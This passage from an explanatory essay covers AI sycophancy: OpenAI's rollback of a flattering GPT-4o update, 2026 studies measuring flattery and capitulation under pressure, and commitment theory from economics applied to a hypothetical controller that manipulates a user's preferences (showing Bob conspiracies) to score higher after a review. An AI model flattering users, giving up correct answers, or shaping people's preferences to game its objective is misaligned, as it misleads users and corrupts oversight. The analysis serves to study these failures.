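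Before launch, OpenAI tried the new version with a small number of users, and the results suggested that they liked it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the launch process included no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update based on the users' response and later called this the wrong decision. It had used user approval both in training the model and in deciding whether to release it, so replies that won approval by flattery counted in the model's favour both times.

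In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". This resembles the clickbait case, in which a short horizon hides later harm. Training favoured replies that users rated highly, and neither statement suggests that the model planned to influence its own training. OpenAI could withdraw the update quickly because it still had the earlier version and was watching how people used the new one.

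### Flattery in current models

OpenAI later tried to correct the problem in training. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) notes that the company's GPT-5 documentation describes a reward signal aimed specifically at reducing sycophancy. Recent measurements suggest that flattery remains common in OpenAI's models and others.

Users' own reactions are part of the difficulty. *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026) summarises a study by Myra Cheng and colleagues, published in *Science* in March 2026. On average, eleven models endorsed users' actions 49 percentage points more often than people did. In experiments with 2,405 participants, those who talked once with a flattering AI became more certain that they were right and less willing to apologise. They also trusted that AI more and were more willing to use it again. If these results hold for ordinary use, ratings and return visits will both favour flattery,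 even where it harms the user's relationships.

In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) compared consumer apps with the direct access that developers use. They gave four models descriptions of personal conflicts from an online forum. The table shows the share of responses that met their criteria for flattery, combined across four measures.

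| Model | Consumer app | Developer access |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 81.6% | 63.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.8% | 45.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.5% | 68.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57.4% | 47.1% |

The rates probably overstate harmful flattery, because some measures count softened criticism and emotional validation, which can be ordinary tact. The clearest measure is how often a model tells both sides of the same conflict that they are not at fault. DeepSeek did so in 43% of cases in its app and 82.3% through developer access, while ChatGPT did so more often in its app. Reviewers who test only one version of a model can therefore be misled about the other.

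Short tests can also mislead. In *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), another AI model played a user who kept insisting on a false claim for up to 25 turns. The table gives the share of 100 questions on which each commercial model ended up asserting the false claim.

| Model | Within 5 turns | Within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% |
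| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% |

The models got between 2% and 8% of the questions wrong from the start, so pressure did not cause those failures. In the models whose written reasoning Tang and colleagues could read, the reasoning still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of the collapses they analysed, even though the model had given way. Few real users would argue so persistently, so the test is better for finding weaknesses than for estimating how often they matter.

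Language models' tendency to agree with the user does not seem to be fading as the models improve. Gubailovsky reports in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* that Stanford researchers retested 50 well-known quirks of language models on 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. Nearly half had practically disappeared, but three had grown stronger, including this tendency.

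### The case for commitment

Economists have long argued that the power to revise a decision can do harm. In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), Kydland and Prescott give the example of a flood plain where the government would prefer nobody to build. It announces that it will not pay for flood defences. But people expect it to give in once there are houses to protect, so they build, and this makes paying for defences the government's best choice.

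The same reasoning applies to inflation. The central bank described earlier did worse by choosing afresh each year than by committing to zero inflation. That example had no unexpected shocks, which are the main argument for discretion. Suppose the same formula for unemployment now includes an additive random shock. People form their expectations before the shock, and the bank chooses inflation after seeing it. This time the government wants 4% unemployment and no inflation, so the loss is (unemployment − 4)² + inflation².

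Without shocks, a firm commitment to zero inflation again produces a smaller loss than free choice, 4 rather than 8. Free choice ends with 2% inflation and unemployment still at 6%.

The table adds shocks that are equally likely to raise or lower unemployment, and gives the average cost.

| Arrangement | No shocks | Shocks of 2 points | Shocks of 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank chooses freely each year | 8 | 10 | 16 |
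| Inflation is always zero | 4 | 8 | 20 |
| Inflation is always half the shock | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| The bank chooses freely but gives inflation three times the weight | 4.4 | 6.9 | 14.4 |

A rigid rule is better than discretion when shocks are small and worse when they are large. A rule that sets the response to each shock in advance is best in both cases. Writing such a rule is easy here because there is only one kind of shock, which everyone can measure, but a real government would have to foresee what might happen.

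The last row follows the economist Kenneth Rogoff's 1985 proposal to appoint a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. This bank maximises the wrong objective, yet it does better in all three columns than a bank that maximises the right one, because its dislike of inflation makes a promise of low inflation believable. The benefit depends on the government not being able to restore the correct weights after people have formed their expectations. This is an unusually strong argument for a fixed proxy, but it applies only where people anticipate what the controller will do.

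A controller that can predict how people will revise its objective is in the same position as the homeowners on the flood plain. If people will give in once it has created a certain situation, it has a reason to create that situation.

### Reviews and separate approval

Most practical arrangements lie between a permanent objective and one that changes with every piece of feedback. Scheduled reviews, for example, keep the objective fixed until the next review. Suppose someone asks Bob about his preferences after the fifth of the ten rounds, and his answers become the objective for the remaining five. If the controller counts only the rounds before the review, it gains nothing by showing him conspiracies, since each showing would lower its total by 100.

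A controller that counts all ten rounds can wait until the fifth round, show him conspiracies once, lose 100, and gain 500 in the second half. Its total of 400 is half of what it would get if each round were scored by his preferences in that round. The review reduces the gain from influencing him, but it also lets the controller prepare for a known date. Designers could make the controller count only the rounds before the next review, but Carroll and colleagues warn that it is often hard to tell whether a system really ignores the future.

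Separate approval deals with the source of the evidence instead of its timing. A change takes effect only if someone outside the controller's influence agrees. The child's parents could do this by settling on one answer before the child asks, which would make a riggable process uninfluenceable. For Bob, a panel that doesn't use the feed could decide whether his new tastes should count.

OpenAI's expert testers provided an informal version of separate approval, but they could not block a launch over personality or tone. After the withdrawal, the company promised to explicitly approve each model's behaviour and to block launches over behaviour problems even when user trials look good. This would have addressed the April 2025 failure if the reviewers had trusted their doubts. Reviewers also need suitable evidence, including long conversations in the public app.

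Independent approvers can also be too slow or too cautious. If they refuse every change, they keep an outdated objective, which can work badly, as the zero-inflation rule does when shocks are large. One compromise is to require separate approval for a new objective but let staff restore the old one at once. This limits how long a bad revision lasts, but it may not undo the effects on people, as the experiment with X's feed suggests.
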